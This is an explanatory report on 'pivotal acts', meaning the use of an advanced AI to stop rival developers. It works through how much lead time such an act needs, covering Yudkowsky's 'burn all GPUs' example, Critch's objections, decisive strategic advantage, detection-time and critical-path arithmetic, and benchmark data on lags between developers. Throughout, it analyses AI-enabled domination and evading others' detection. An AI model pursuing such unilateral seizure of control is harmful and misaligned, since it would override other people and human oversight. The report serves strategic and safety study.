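# How much lead time a decisive AI-enabled act against rival developers would need

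## What a decisive act is and why its duration matters

In a decisive act, one actor uses a very capable AI system to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. The actor could be a company, a government or a joint project. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their builders intend, came up with the idea and usually call it a "pivotal act".

The idea of a decisive act comes from a worry about the developers who succeed after the first. Even if the first group to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as able as people across most intellectual work) makes it safe, other groups still have chips and know roughly how to build such systems, and one of them may be less careful. On this view, a safe first system doesn't reduce that danger unless somebody uses it to change the situation for everyone. The first developer can only do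 that alone while it's ahead, so any plan to act alone has a time limit.

### The term and its guarded definition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined the term "pivotal act" in 2015 on Arbital, an online reference work. The term caught on after MIRI published a series of conversations about alignment in 2021, according to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), a post by Raemon on the forum LessWrong. Raemon suspected that most people had picked up the term from context and never read the Arbital article.

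Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". "Pivotal" once covered catastrophes too, but by late 2021 researchers used it only for events that secure a win or make one much more likely.

Arbital calls this a guarded definition, meaning one that people will be tempted to stretch. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety", and an applicant proposes a paper on robotic trucks and unemployment. The applicant argues that unemployment could slow growth, which could make countries more hostile, which could make an arms race harder to prevent. Each step is defensible, but the guard is meant to block such arguments because the paper would be one small input among thousands into international goodwill, and the grant would fund ordinary research in the name of preventing extinction.

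Arbital explains the threshold with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for fatal. Cards are dealt until an ace turns up. A card that moves the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, even though the game continues. A card that slows the dealing by 1% isn't pivotal, nor is one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, though the second would be welcome. By this standard, Arbital rules out curing cancer and making a billion dollars on the stock market, and it treats a world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technology as a borderline case.

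Stopping rivals is only one of the candidates on Arbital's list. Another is to copy fifty human researchers into software and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they can work on alignment without hurry. Rivals would carry on as before, but each researcher would get about 27 years of thinking time per calendar day.

People disagree about whether a delay alone counts as a decisive act. Raemon complained that people had begun to use the term for anything that holds AGI back by a few years or decades. A commenter on Raemon's post replied that a delay can qualify if a second plan makes use of it. For example, a six-year delay is enough if that plan needs humanity to survive for six years. So both the time the act takes and the time its effect lasts matter, and how long the effect needs to last depends on what the actor plans to do with that time.

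### The example of burning all GPUs

The best-known example of a decisive act is "burn all GPUs", from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). GPUs are the processors on which developers train and run large AI models. Yudkowsky argues that whoever has AGI first must carry out some act strong enough to prevent others from building unaligned AGI.

He says in the same passage that he would not want anyone to do this. The machines in his example would have to find their targets throughout a very complicated world, which would make the system needlessly hard to align. He also believes that every known act that would be strong enough is one people consider unacceptable to discuss. So he chose an example he could disown, which he calls a "mild overestimate" of the power a real act would need.

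Yudkowsky tests proposals for aligning AI by asking whether they could align a system capable of shutting down all the world's GPUs. He thinks most fail immediately, because either the system couldn't do anything so powerful or the proposal wouldn't make it safe. From this he concludes that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning tasks that would stop everyone else but that a harmlessly weak system could perform. If he's right, a developer can't save time by acting early with a modest system. It has to align a dangerous one first, and its lead shrinks in the meantime.

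*AGI Ruin* gives several figures for how long the developer has before rivals catch up. It says that two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to do so too. It also describes Facebook's AI laboratory catching up in six months, and its passage on GPUs speaks of "six months or three years". Yudkowsky derives none of these numbers, and they date from 2022, so they are better read as indications of the kind of deadline he has in mind than as estimates. The range matters for planning, because a plan that needs eighteen months would fit easily within three years but could not be completed in six months.

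The example also leaves out how governments would respond. In the Alignment Forum comments on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, one reader pointed out that every government on Earth would treat the team that destroyed the chips as an enemy, and that countries would rebuild the factories and race harder than before. Another commenter agreed that melting the GPUs would not by itself be a pivotal act, since nothing would prevent the manufacture of new ones. The first commenter also suggested that any real pivotal act would turn the AI team into something like a world government. Whether or not that is right, destroying the chips would be only one stage of the work.

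### Critch's objection and the reply

The post discussed there was *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) by Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who had met at least a dozen people earnestly advocating such acts. Critch agrees with them that AGI could cause extinction and that, if other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. He rejects their conclusion that the first developer should shut the others down by force. He argues that a developer close to AGI will already have surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology. He says the advocates simply assume that the laboratory must do everything itself.

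Critch's other objection concerns the years before the act. A laboratory that plans to attack its competitors has to hire people who are comfortable with that. When staff leave and talk, competitors learn that the laboratory is willing to violate their property, so they fear for their safety and take more risks to get ahead. Inside the laboratory, people feel pressure to use the powerful system quickly, before anyone can stop them. Critch doesn't discuss lead time, but his argument implies that a leaked plan would make rivals speed up and so use up the lead it depends on. He doesn't object to society having some emergency means of shutting down runaway AI, only to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build it.

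Two months later, Critch proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). In a pivotal process, many actors achieve the same safety over time, without any one of them imposing it. His example is a much more secure internet with a distributed network that can physically shut down equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and approved parts of it. Critch concedes that the coordination would be very difficult and doesn't predict success. He claims only that the attempt would be safer and more practical, because it could proceed in parts and wouldn't repeatedly alarm others.

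Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Somebody, he said, would have to monitor the world's computers and decide what to do about countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening these things are.

In a longer reply in the same discussion, one participant welcomed processes but refused to limit the search to them. They argued that if there is even a 10% chance that humanity will need a single act, making the subject taboo means giving up on the worlds where it does. They added that a cautious project that declines to act may be safer in the sense that it is less likely to *cause* a disaster, but disaster may still follow if a careless project overtakes it. They expected some AGI system to destroy the world within a few years of the first one unless an act or a process was complete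 by then. So the many-actor route also has a deadline, though it can take longer than one developer's lead.

Much of this depends on whether governments can be persuaded in time. One of Critch's critics in the Alignment Forum comments noted that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous, even though its risks are much easier to grasp than those of AI. The same critic thought that a project aiming to act alone was "multiple orders of magnitude" more likely to succeed, but gave no calculation. About a year later, the critic conceded a little ground to Critch because governments had moved slightly closer to restricting AI than the first comment had implied they would.

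Some participants also think that safety in complex systems comes mostly from many overlapping measures, and one commenter under Raemon's post cited nuclear power plants as the model. Defenders of single acts reply that AGI is a new kind of event and that general rules about complex systems are little help in understanding it. Neither side has a test that would settle the disagreement in advance.

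### Advantage, lead, gap and takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a position so superior that its holder could achieve complete world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which expects the first actor with superintelligence to obtain this position. Such an actor could stop every other AI programme by threat or by force, so a decisive strategic advantage would be sufficient for a decisive act. It would also be necessary unless some narrower capability were enough, and the commenter who foresaw a world government doubted that one would be.

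A *lead* is the calendar time until the nearest rival has the capability that the leader has now. The *capability gap* is how much better the leader's system is than the rival's at one moment. A given lead means a larger gap when progress is faster, though people often treat the two as interchangeable. If a leader is four months ahead and capability (on some agreed scale) doubles every four months, the leader's system is twice as good as the rival's. If progress speeds up for both until capability doubles every month, the same four-month lead makes the leader's system sixteen times as good.

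*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If takeoff is fast, each month of lead matters more. The dominance doctrine relies on this. Its proponents expect that once AI systems do most AI research, any gap will widen at an accelerating rate, so that a small lead becomes insurmountable. Amadori and colleagues cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the view that a lead of months could be decisive, because months might separate a roughly human-level system from a substantially superhuman one.

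This may well be right about the gap, but it doesn't lengthen the lead. A rival that retraces the leader's path four months behind will reach the leader's present capability in four months, however far ahead the leader is by then. That is the date that counts for a decisive act, because a rival becomes dangerous once its own system could do catastrophic harm, even if it hasn't caught the leader. A wide gap lets the leader accomplish more before that date but doesn't delay it.

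### Whether the act fits inside the lead

A decisive act fails if it takes longer than the developer's lead. If a developer is one year ahead and needs two years to prepare and finish the act, its rival will have a dangerous system halfway through. The developer may have even less time if the rival discovers the preparations and responds. A decisive act therefore requires either a short duration or a long lead, and its advocates and critics disagree mainly about how short it could be.

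The case for a short act starts from the claim that human timescales are a poor guide to what a superhuman system could do. *AGI Ruin* points to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Yudkowsky expects much smarter systems to need less evidence than people do to reach the same conclusions, and he thinks one with even modest access to the outside world could soon build its own means of production, independent of human industry. Under the dominance doctrine, AI could also loosen the material limits on its own progress, for instance by designing better chips. On this view, a project takes people ten years because they think slowly, coordinate badly and repeat their mistakes, and a system without these faults would complete every stage faster, including those that look physical.

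Sceptics answer that intelligence speeds up only the thinking part of a job. Building factories, running experiments and getting government approval still take time. If a project needs ten months of design followed by ten months of construction and testing, a system that designs a hundred times faster cuts the total from twenty months to a little over ten. Further gains in intelligence then hardly matter until construction and testing speed up as well. Rivals also have AI systems of their own, so a takeoff that speeds up the leader may speed them up too. The experts whom Amadori and colleagues group under the "replacement doctrine" go further. They expect that AI will never give one actor the military means to prevail over all the others, in which case no lead would be long enough.

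AlphaZero is weaker evidence for the fast view than it seems. Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, so the program could easily play millions of games, and losing did no harm. Yudkowsky himself stresses that a decisive act allows no comparable practice. A developer can't make a million failed attempts at a new physical technology, and people would notice a failed attempt at burning all GPUs. He draws a conclusion about alignment from this, but it also affects speed, because a developer that can't rehearse must either spend time gathering evidence in other ways or go ahead with less of it.

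The sceptics' argument also has a gap. It assumes that construction and approval would take as long as they do now, but a system much cleverer than its builders might find a way to avoid the slow step altogether. Both sides can agree that design and analysis would become very fast. They disagree about whether there would still be an unavoidable stage whose pace the developer could not control. If the developer had a lead of six months, a single stage of that kind lasting a year would be enough to defeat the plan.

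## How to set up the estimate

To tell whether a decisive act fits inside its lead, a developer has to compare how long the necessary steps take together with the time available. Both are easy to misjudge because steps overlap, better AI speeds up only some of them, and the time available can run out well before a rival catches up. The worked examples use invented durations to show the arithmetic.

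### When the clock starts and stops

The required lead runs from when the leader's system is capable enough to carry out the act until rivals can no longer build a dangerous system. It includes the time for everything the developer must still do with the finished system, such as checking that it is safe to use and arguing over whether to use it, but not the time spent training it.

Finishing the act doesn't necessarily stop the clock. Suppose a developer disables its rivals' chips in one month and then needs five months to set up inspections that prevent anyone from replacing them. That part of the plan takes six months, not one. If the inspectors then have to keep working for twenty years, those years add nothing to the required lead, because by then rivals can't build anything dangerous and the developer is no longer racing them. (Any time that rivals lose while their chips are out of action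 lengthens the lead, so it belongs on the other side of the comparison.)

The act may need a more capable system than a catastrophe does. Suppose the leader's system becomes dangerous in January but can't perform the act until April, and the nearest rival is six months behind. The rival's system becomes dangerous in July, so the leader has only three months, from April, in which to act. The examples that follow assume that both need the same level of capability, which favours the leader.

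### Adding up the steps

Engineers at DuPont and Remington Rand developed the critical path method in the late 1950s to schedule large projects. Planners list the tasks, estimate how long each one takes and note which tasks must wait for others. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, from a US government guide to scheduling, defines the critical path as the path of longest duration through the sequence. This path sets the earliest date the project can finish, and a delay to any task on it can push that date back.

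Suppose a developer needs four months to validate its system, six months to manufacture some equipment and one month to act. If each step has to wait for the one before, the total is eleven months. If manufacturing can run at the same time as validation, only the longer of the two counts toward the total, which falls to seven months. Validation then finishes two months before manufacturing, so speeding it up would not shorten the total.

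Now suppose the developer started manufacturing five months before its system was ready. Only one month of manufacturing remains at that point, so validation becomes the longer step and the total is five months. Every week saved on validation now shortens the plan, while faster manufacturing would make no difference. So estimating the total requires knowing which stages overlap and which began early, as well as how long each one takes.

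Only steps that don't need the new system can start early. A developer can build a general-purpose factory in advance, but it can't manufacture a device that the system has yet to invent. Anyone who expects the AI to invent the means of acting therefore can't also assume that those means will already exist when the AI is ready. The developer could save some time by starting to build before it has finished checking the design, but it would have to start again if the design failed the check.

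### The deadline

The developer must finish before a rival catches up. It must also finish before a rival discovers the preparations and does something about them. The time available is whichever of these runs out first:

deadline = min(L, D + R)

L is the lead, D is the time until a rival discovers the preparations, and R is the time the rival then needs to respond. If L is 6 months, D is 2 and R is 1, the deadline is D + R = 3 months, and half of the lead is useless. Doubling the lead to 12 months wouldn't help, but keeping the preparations secret for another month would extend the deadline by a month.

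Arms controllers use a similar sum. In negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, "breakout time" meant the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency, wrote in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* that negotiators should think of the breakout time they allow as detection time plus action time. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*, supporters of the eventual deal valued its twelve-month breakout time because it gave other countries time to respond. Like Iran in this calculation, a developer planning a decisive act would have to finish before others could detect and stop it.

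Heinonen found both terms hard to estimate. If Iran didn't try to hide a violation, he expected inspectors to notice it within about two weeks. If Iran did try to hide it, the first environmental samples would take at least two months to analyse, and further samples and clarifications would take at least another month. He also pointed out that the Russian centrifuge programme went undetected for years. D can therefore vary from weeks to years depending on what the developer does and how well it hides its actions, and a single best guess would conceal most of the uncertainty.

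Early preparation can also shorten D. If rivals would notice a factory seven months after work on it begins, and the developer begins five months before its system is ready, then D is only two months when the clock starts. In the manufacturing example, the early start cut the total from seven months to five. With D = 2 and R = 1, the developer would still be two months too slow, partly because the early start shortened D.

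D + R might even end before the clock starts. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if states can see early on that a project will end in a decisive military advantage, they can halt it by force or coercion before the advantage exists. In that case, acting faster afterwards would not save the plan. Their argument assumes that states understand what advanced AI could do and act rationally to protect themselves. They take these assumptions from the case for racing and don't try to prove them.

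The formula also slightly favors the leader, because it treats L and D as independent. If Critch is right that a leaked plan makes rivals speed up, discovery both shortens L and starts the countdown on R.

### From a measured lag to the lead

L is about the future, but the easiest thing to observe is how long ago the leader had what its rival has today. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of agreements to pause AI, calls this the calendar lag and distinguishes it from catch-up time, the time the follower would need to match a leader that had stopped.

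In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes about 11% of the capability gap each month. A follower that starts six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. If the leader halts, diffusion slows as the gap closes, and the follower needs twelve months to catch up. But a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. This is less than six months because computing power keeps growing, so the follower makes the same progress with more of it than the leader had.

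The same six-month lag can therefore correspond to 4.4 months or to twelve. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of any country's position, but the distinction doesn't depend on them. The twelve-month figure assumes that the leader stops advancing. In Gan's equation, a leader that keeps advancing keeps the gap open, so more knowledge flows to the follower, which then reaches the leader's present level sooner. A developer that kept improving its system during the preparations would have less than twelve months unless it also stopped the leaks.

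A pause can shorten the leader's lead time even if neither side advances. When both sides in the model pause for two years, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74 months, although the capability gap hasn't changed. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a follower that broke the agreement could close the gap faster.

### How AI speed changes the sum

Faster AI shortens the steps that consist of thinking. For example, a project might need ten months of design followed by twelve months of construction. If AI makes design ten times faster, design takes one month and construction still takes twelve, so the total falls from 22 months to 13 and the whole project is only about 1.7 times faster.

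*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which concerns chip design, gives the general formula. If a fraction f of a sequential job speeds up by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Making a fifth of the work twenty times faster makes the whole project 1.235 times faster, and the limit at infinite speed is 1.25. This follows from Amdahl's law, which was formulated in 1967 for computers with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people working with AI agents, where the slow part is human thought about whatever is new in a task, and adding agents doesn't speed that up. So a committee that has to understand a plan before approving it could delay a project just as physical work such as construction does.

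The formula holds only for steps that follow one another. If design and construction run at the same time and construction takes longer, faster design saves no time. The critical path should therefore be worked out from the steps' new durations, because it may no longer include the same steps.

It's also hard to tell which work AI would speed up. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says automation speeds up only the cognitive part of research, since artificial researchers still have to run experiments and collect data. The benefit of extra computing power for this work depends on the field. If four of the ten months of design in the example were experiments at a fixed pace, AI that made thinking ten times faster would leave 0.6 months of thinking, four of experiments and twelve of construction, or 16.6 months in total. Even AI research has such delays. According to the *International AI Safety Report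 2026* (2026), it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model.

A superhuman system that found a way around the slow step would change the formula's inputs. If it designed something that took three months to build instead of twelve, the total would fall to four months, saving far more time than designing faster could. The formula doesn't show whether such a design exists.

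The speed of AI progress also affects how much lead is needed. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a thirty-year technological lead would have been enough to conquer the world. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He reasoned that if AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and that one project could plausibly get that far ahead.

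*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdraws the argument because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. Two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart get further apart in distance but stay three seconds apart. The same is true of two projects if each relies entirely on its own discoveries. Public research helps everyone, like a strong wind pushing both cars, so if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from it, the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

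Faster AI progress can leave the leader worse off if it shortens the lead more than it shortens the project. Suppose the lead consists of ideas that a rival would need six months to rediscover, and general progress speeds up tenfold for both of them. The rival now needs about 18 days, while the 22-month project still takes 13 months. The project used to take nearly four times as long as the lead, and it now takes more than twenty times as long. This is the worst case, in which the rival shares the whole speed-up. Even so, Kokotajlo wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage.

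### Acts that buy time

An act that only delays a rival can give a developer time for a second, longer act. If the developer has a lead of L months and spends t months on an act that sets the rival back by d months, its remaining lead is L − t + d. For example, if the lead is four months, an act that takes two months and delays the rival by six leaves the developer with a lead of eight months. The developer gains lead time whenever the delay is longer than the act, provided that it finishes the act before the original lead runs out.

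Suppose the full plan needs nine months, but the developer's lead is only four. A delaying act that takes two months would keep the rival from catching up until month ten. If the developer can work on the full plan during the delaying act, it finishes in month nine, a month before the rival catches up. If the same people and computers have to do both jobs in turn, it finishes in month eleven, a month too late.

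These sums treat the delay as known, but a six-month shutdown may set a rival back by more or less than six months. Its researchers could keep improving their algorithms without their chips, or they could leave for good. A delaying act may also end the secrecy that the rest of the plan depends on. Once the rival knows who was responsible, the developer has only R before a response. If R is one month and the act did nothing to weaken the rival's ability to respond, the developer has one month left instead of eight.

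### How many levels ahead

So far "capable enough" has meant a fixed level of ability, but it may depend on how capable rivals' AI is. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) imagine AI passing through numbered capability levels. They argue that a one-level lead may never give a decisive strategic advantage, though advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level it does. A leader might need to be at level 30 while its competitors are at level 15. One of their reasons is that military strength depends largely on having many weapons, and slightly better AI may not let a country manufacture them fast enough because progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

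This requires a minimum pace of progress as well as a minimum lead. To be fifteen levels ahead of a rival that lags by six months, the leader must have been passing a level about every twelve days. At one level a month, it would be only six levels ahead, and its time to act would never begin, however quickly it could act once ready.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a leader could maintain such a gap. Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, partly because followers can train their systems on the outputs of the leader's systems. A capable state could also steal the model, which might suddenly erase most of the lead. They don't expect companies to be able to rule out such theft soon. They grant that these arguments aren't conclusive, since AI may also improve the defences.

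The obvious objection is that in an intelligence explosion, AI at each level would quickly build the next, so fifteen levels might pass within a lead of a few months. They reply that a decisive strategic advantage requires someone to stay in control of the leading systems, and that such rapid development makes losing control more likely.

The reply shows only that the leader might be unable to use the gap, not that the gap would fail to open. An explosion cuts the time per level but may lengthen validation, because the developer has to vouch for a system many levels beyond any it has experience with. A slower climb would ease that problem, but Katzke and Futerman think a leader is unlikely to win by pulling away gradually, because the losers would see the result coming and intervene, and the gains would spread across borders in the meantime.

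The argument from levels concerns an advantage big enough to dominate other countries. An act that didn't require military superiority might work with a much smaller gap. The levels 15 and 30 are illustrations, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't estimate how large the gap would have to be.

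## How large the leads have been

The length of the lead is the best-documented part of the estimate. Several organisations test AI models as they come out, and the scores and release dates show how long rivals took to match the first developer to reach a given level. These figures describe today's models, and a developer with a far more capable system might have a longer or shorter lead.

The size of a lead depends largely on who the nearest rival is. American companies are usually within a few months of one another. Chinese developers are further behind, and so are developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

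### Between the leading companies

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, led the index, for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led for 98 days, the longest lead since GPT-4's.

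The seven-week figure understates the gap between companies, because the model that takes first place often comes from the same company as the one it replaces. GPT-5 lost first place after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, also from OpenAI. No other company matched GPT-5 until Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro, so OpenAI would have had a lead of 103 days for a plan that needed a system as good as GPT-5. The table gives the same count for seven models that led the index, using Epoch's published scores and dates.

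| Leading model | Released | First match by another company | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 14, 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 17, 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 98 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 16, 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 84 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 7, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | November 18, 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
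| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 11, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 |

Excluding GPT-4, the waits range from 23 to 103 days, with a median of 84. Only one lead lasted almost a year, and it was the first in the series. OpenAI led in six of the seven cases, but three companies caught up with it, so a leader can't estimate its lead by watching a single competitor.

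Small differences in score mean little. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on Epoch AI's index from GPT-5.5 Pro, by 161 points to 160. In the scores Epoch published with its study of leads, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. Epoch refits the index as it adds benchmarks and models, which can shift old scores slightly. It counts any higher score as a change of leader, and says several of the leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

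### Between the United States and China

Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score and counts back to the last day on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The 14-month lag comes from GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

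Averaging the gap over days understates the lead of a developer that has just released a model. Suppose the United States releases a better model every six months and China matches each one seven months after its release. When China matches a model, the next American model is already a month old, so the method gives a gap of one month. The gap then grows to seven months by the time China matches that next model. The average is four months, although every American model had a lead of seven months.

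The leads are longer when measured from a model's release until a Chinese model matches it. In scores Epoch AI published in 2026, the first Chinese model to pass o3 was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, nine months after o3's release. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 passed GPT-5 after eight months, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max came within a quarter of a point of Gemini 3 Pro after six. The gap might be narrowing, but three cases are too few to tell, and the last is a near-tie.

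In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated an open-weight model that Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. Based on the tasks each model solved, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 higher, placing its coding ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it between three weeks and two months behind. CAISI tested this with PortBench, a private coding benchmark that it built, in which models must rewrite a program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 60.7%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, GLM-5.2 was only 12 points behind. Nearly every model scored above 95% on three sets of competition maths problems, so those tests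 could hardly show a gap.

### Between closed and open-weight models

The open-weight gap matters for a decisive act because once an open model is dangerous, anyone with enough chips can run it, and the developer has to stop far more than a few laboratories. In practice this gap is close to the gap for Chinese models, since nearly all the leading ones have open weights. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which is closed, is an exception.

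From January to late May 2026, open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Epoch used a lenient test, which counted an open model as having caught up if it outscored the closed one in at least 5% of many random resamples of the benchmark results. When the open model's score had to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch adds that both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones.

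The lag between closed and open models has been both longer and shorter in the past. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses the WeirdML benchmark, found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4's ability. The first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, arrived only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Epoch's average lag for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

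*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts the lag on cyber tasks at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill and attempted five times. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack on its own. One of these has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

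The newest estimates of the lag are no shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, when the best open model was GLM-5.3. A September test of reasoning about furniture assembly gave a lag of about seven months. AISI and Epoch use different tasks, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

Several groups measured GLM-5.2, and their estimates show how much the choice of test matters. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) bases its estimate on an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis.

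| Measure | Closest earlier closed model | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber ability, CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated networks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Capabilities Index, from the scores of Epoch AI | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

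The highest estimate is twice the lowest. A decisive act would probably involve long projects with many dependent steps, so the simulated networks, though fewer, may be a better guide than the short tasks.

All of these lags also describe past models. AISI says that in April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, and AISI warns that this doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jumps. If open models take longer to make them, the developers that led in April 2026 had more time than a lag of four to seven months suggests.

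### From index points to months

An index score measures the capability gap, not the lead, but the pace of progress can turn one into the other. Epoch put that pace at about 15 points a year in data up to December 2025 and at 14 in September 2026. In the same month, two frontier models came out two days apart with scores 2 points apart. Dividing the gap by the pace gives:

2 / 15 = 0.13 years, or 1.6 months

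2 / 14 = 0.14 years, or 1.7 months

The gap therefore equalled a little under two months of progress, although the models were released only two days apart. The release dates are almost useless for measuring this lead because the weaker model hadn't reached the stronger one's level. The weaker model's developer would need just under two months to catch up if it improved steadily at the pace of the frontier. But companies improve in jumps, so its next model could close the gap in three weeks or leave it open for three months.

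The same conversion provides a check on the open-weight figures. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points, which converts to 6.4 to 6.9 months. That is close to the six months from the strict count and well above the four months from the lenient one.

A gap of 2 points is also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158 to 170, a range equal to nearly ten months of progress. The interval for Claude Fable 5 is almost the same, so much of that uncertainty probably affects all the top models alike, which would make the difference between two models more certain than either score. Even so, a two-month lead based on a 2-point gap is too uncertain to plan around.

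### What public scores leave out

The largest omission is unreleased models. Epoch AI says that leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. A developer planning a decisive act would also have an obvious reason to withhold its system.

OpenAI's o3 gives an idea of how much this can matter. OpenAI announced the model on December 20, 2024, but released it on April 16, 2025. Counted from the release, xAI matched it in 84 days. Counted from the announcement, it took 201 days, assuming that the announced version was as good as the released one. The second figure is too long if xAI also had its model for some time before releasing it. In general,

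true lead = public lead + leader's holding time − rival's holding time

where holding time is how long a company has a model before releasing it. If the public lead is three months, the leader held its model for four months and the rival held its own for one, the true lead is six months. If the rival held its model for eight months, the true lead is minus one month, and the apparent leader was behind all along. A developer knows its own holding time but has to guess its rivals', so it can't be sure even that it is ahead.

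A company's newest release may not be its best model, so anyone who judges the company by that release may underestimate it. CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which existed by April 2026, alongside Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released at the end of May. Mythos Preview scored higher on eight of nine benchmarks, including PortBench, where it scored 80.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

Scores also leave out how many copies of a model its owner can run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A rival with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips can't run as many copies. This could slow whatever the rival uses the model for, but one dangerous system may be enough to defeat the purpose of a decisive act.

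### What shortens a lead

Theft is the fastest way to lose a lead, because a thief who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) doesn't have to train anything. The thief still needs chips to run the model and gets only that one version.

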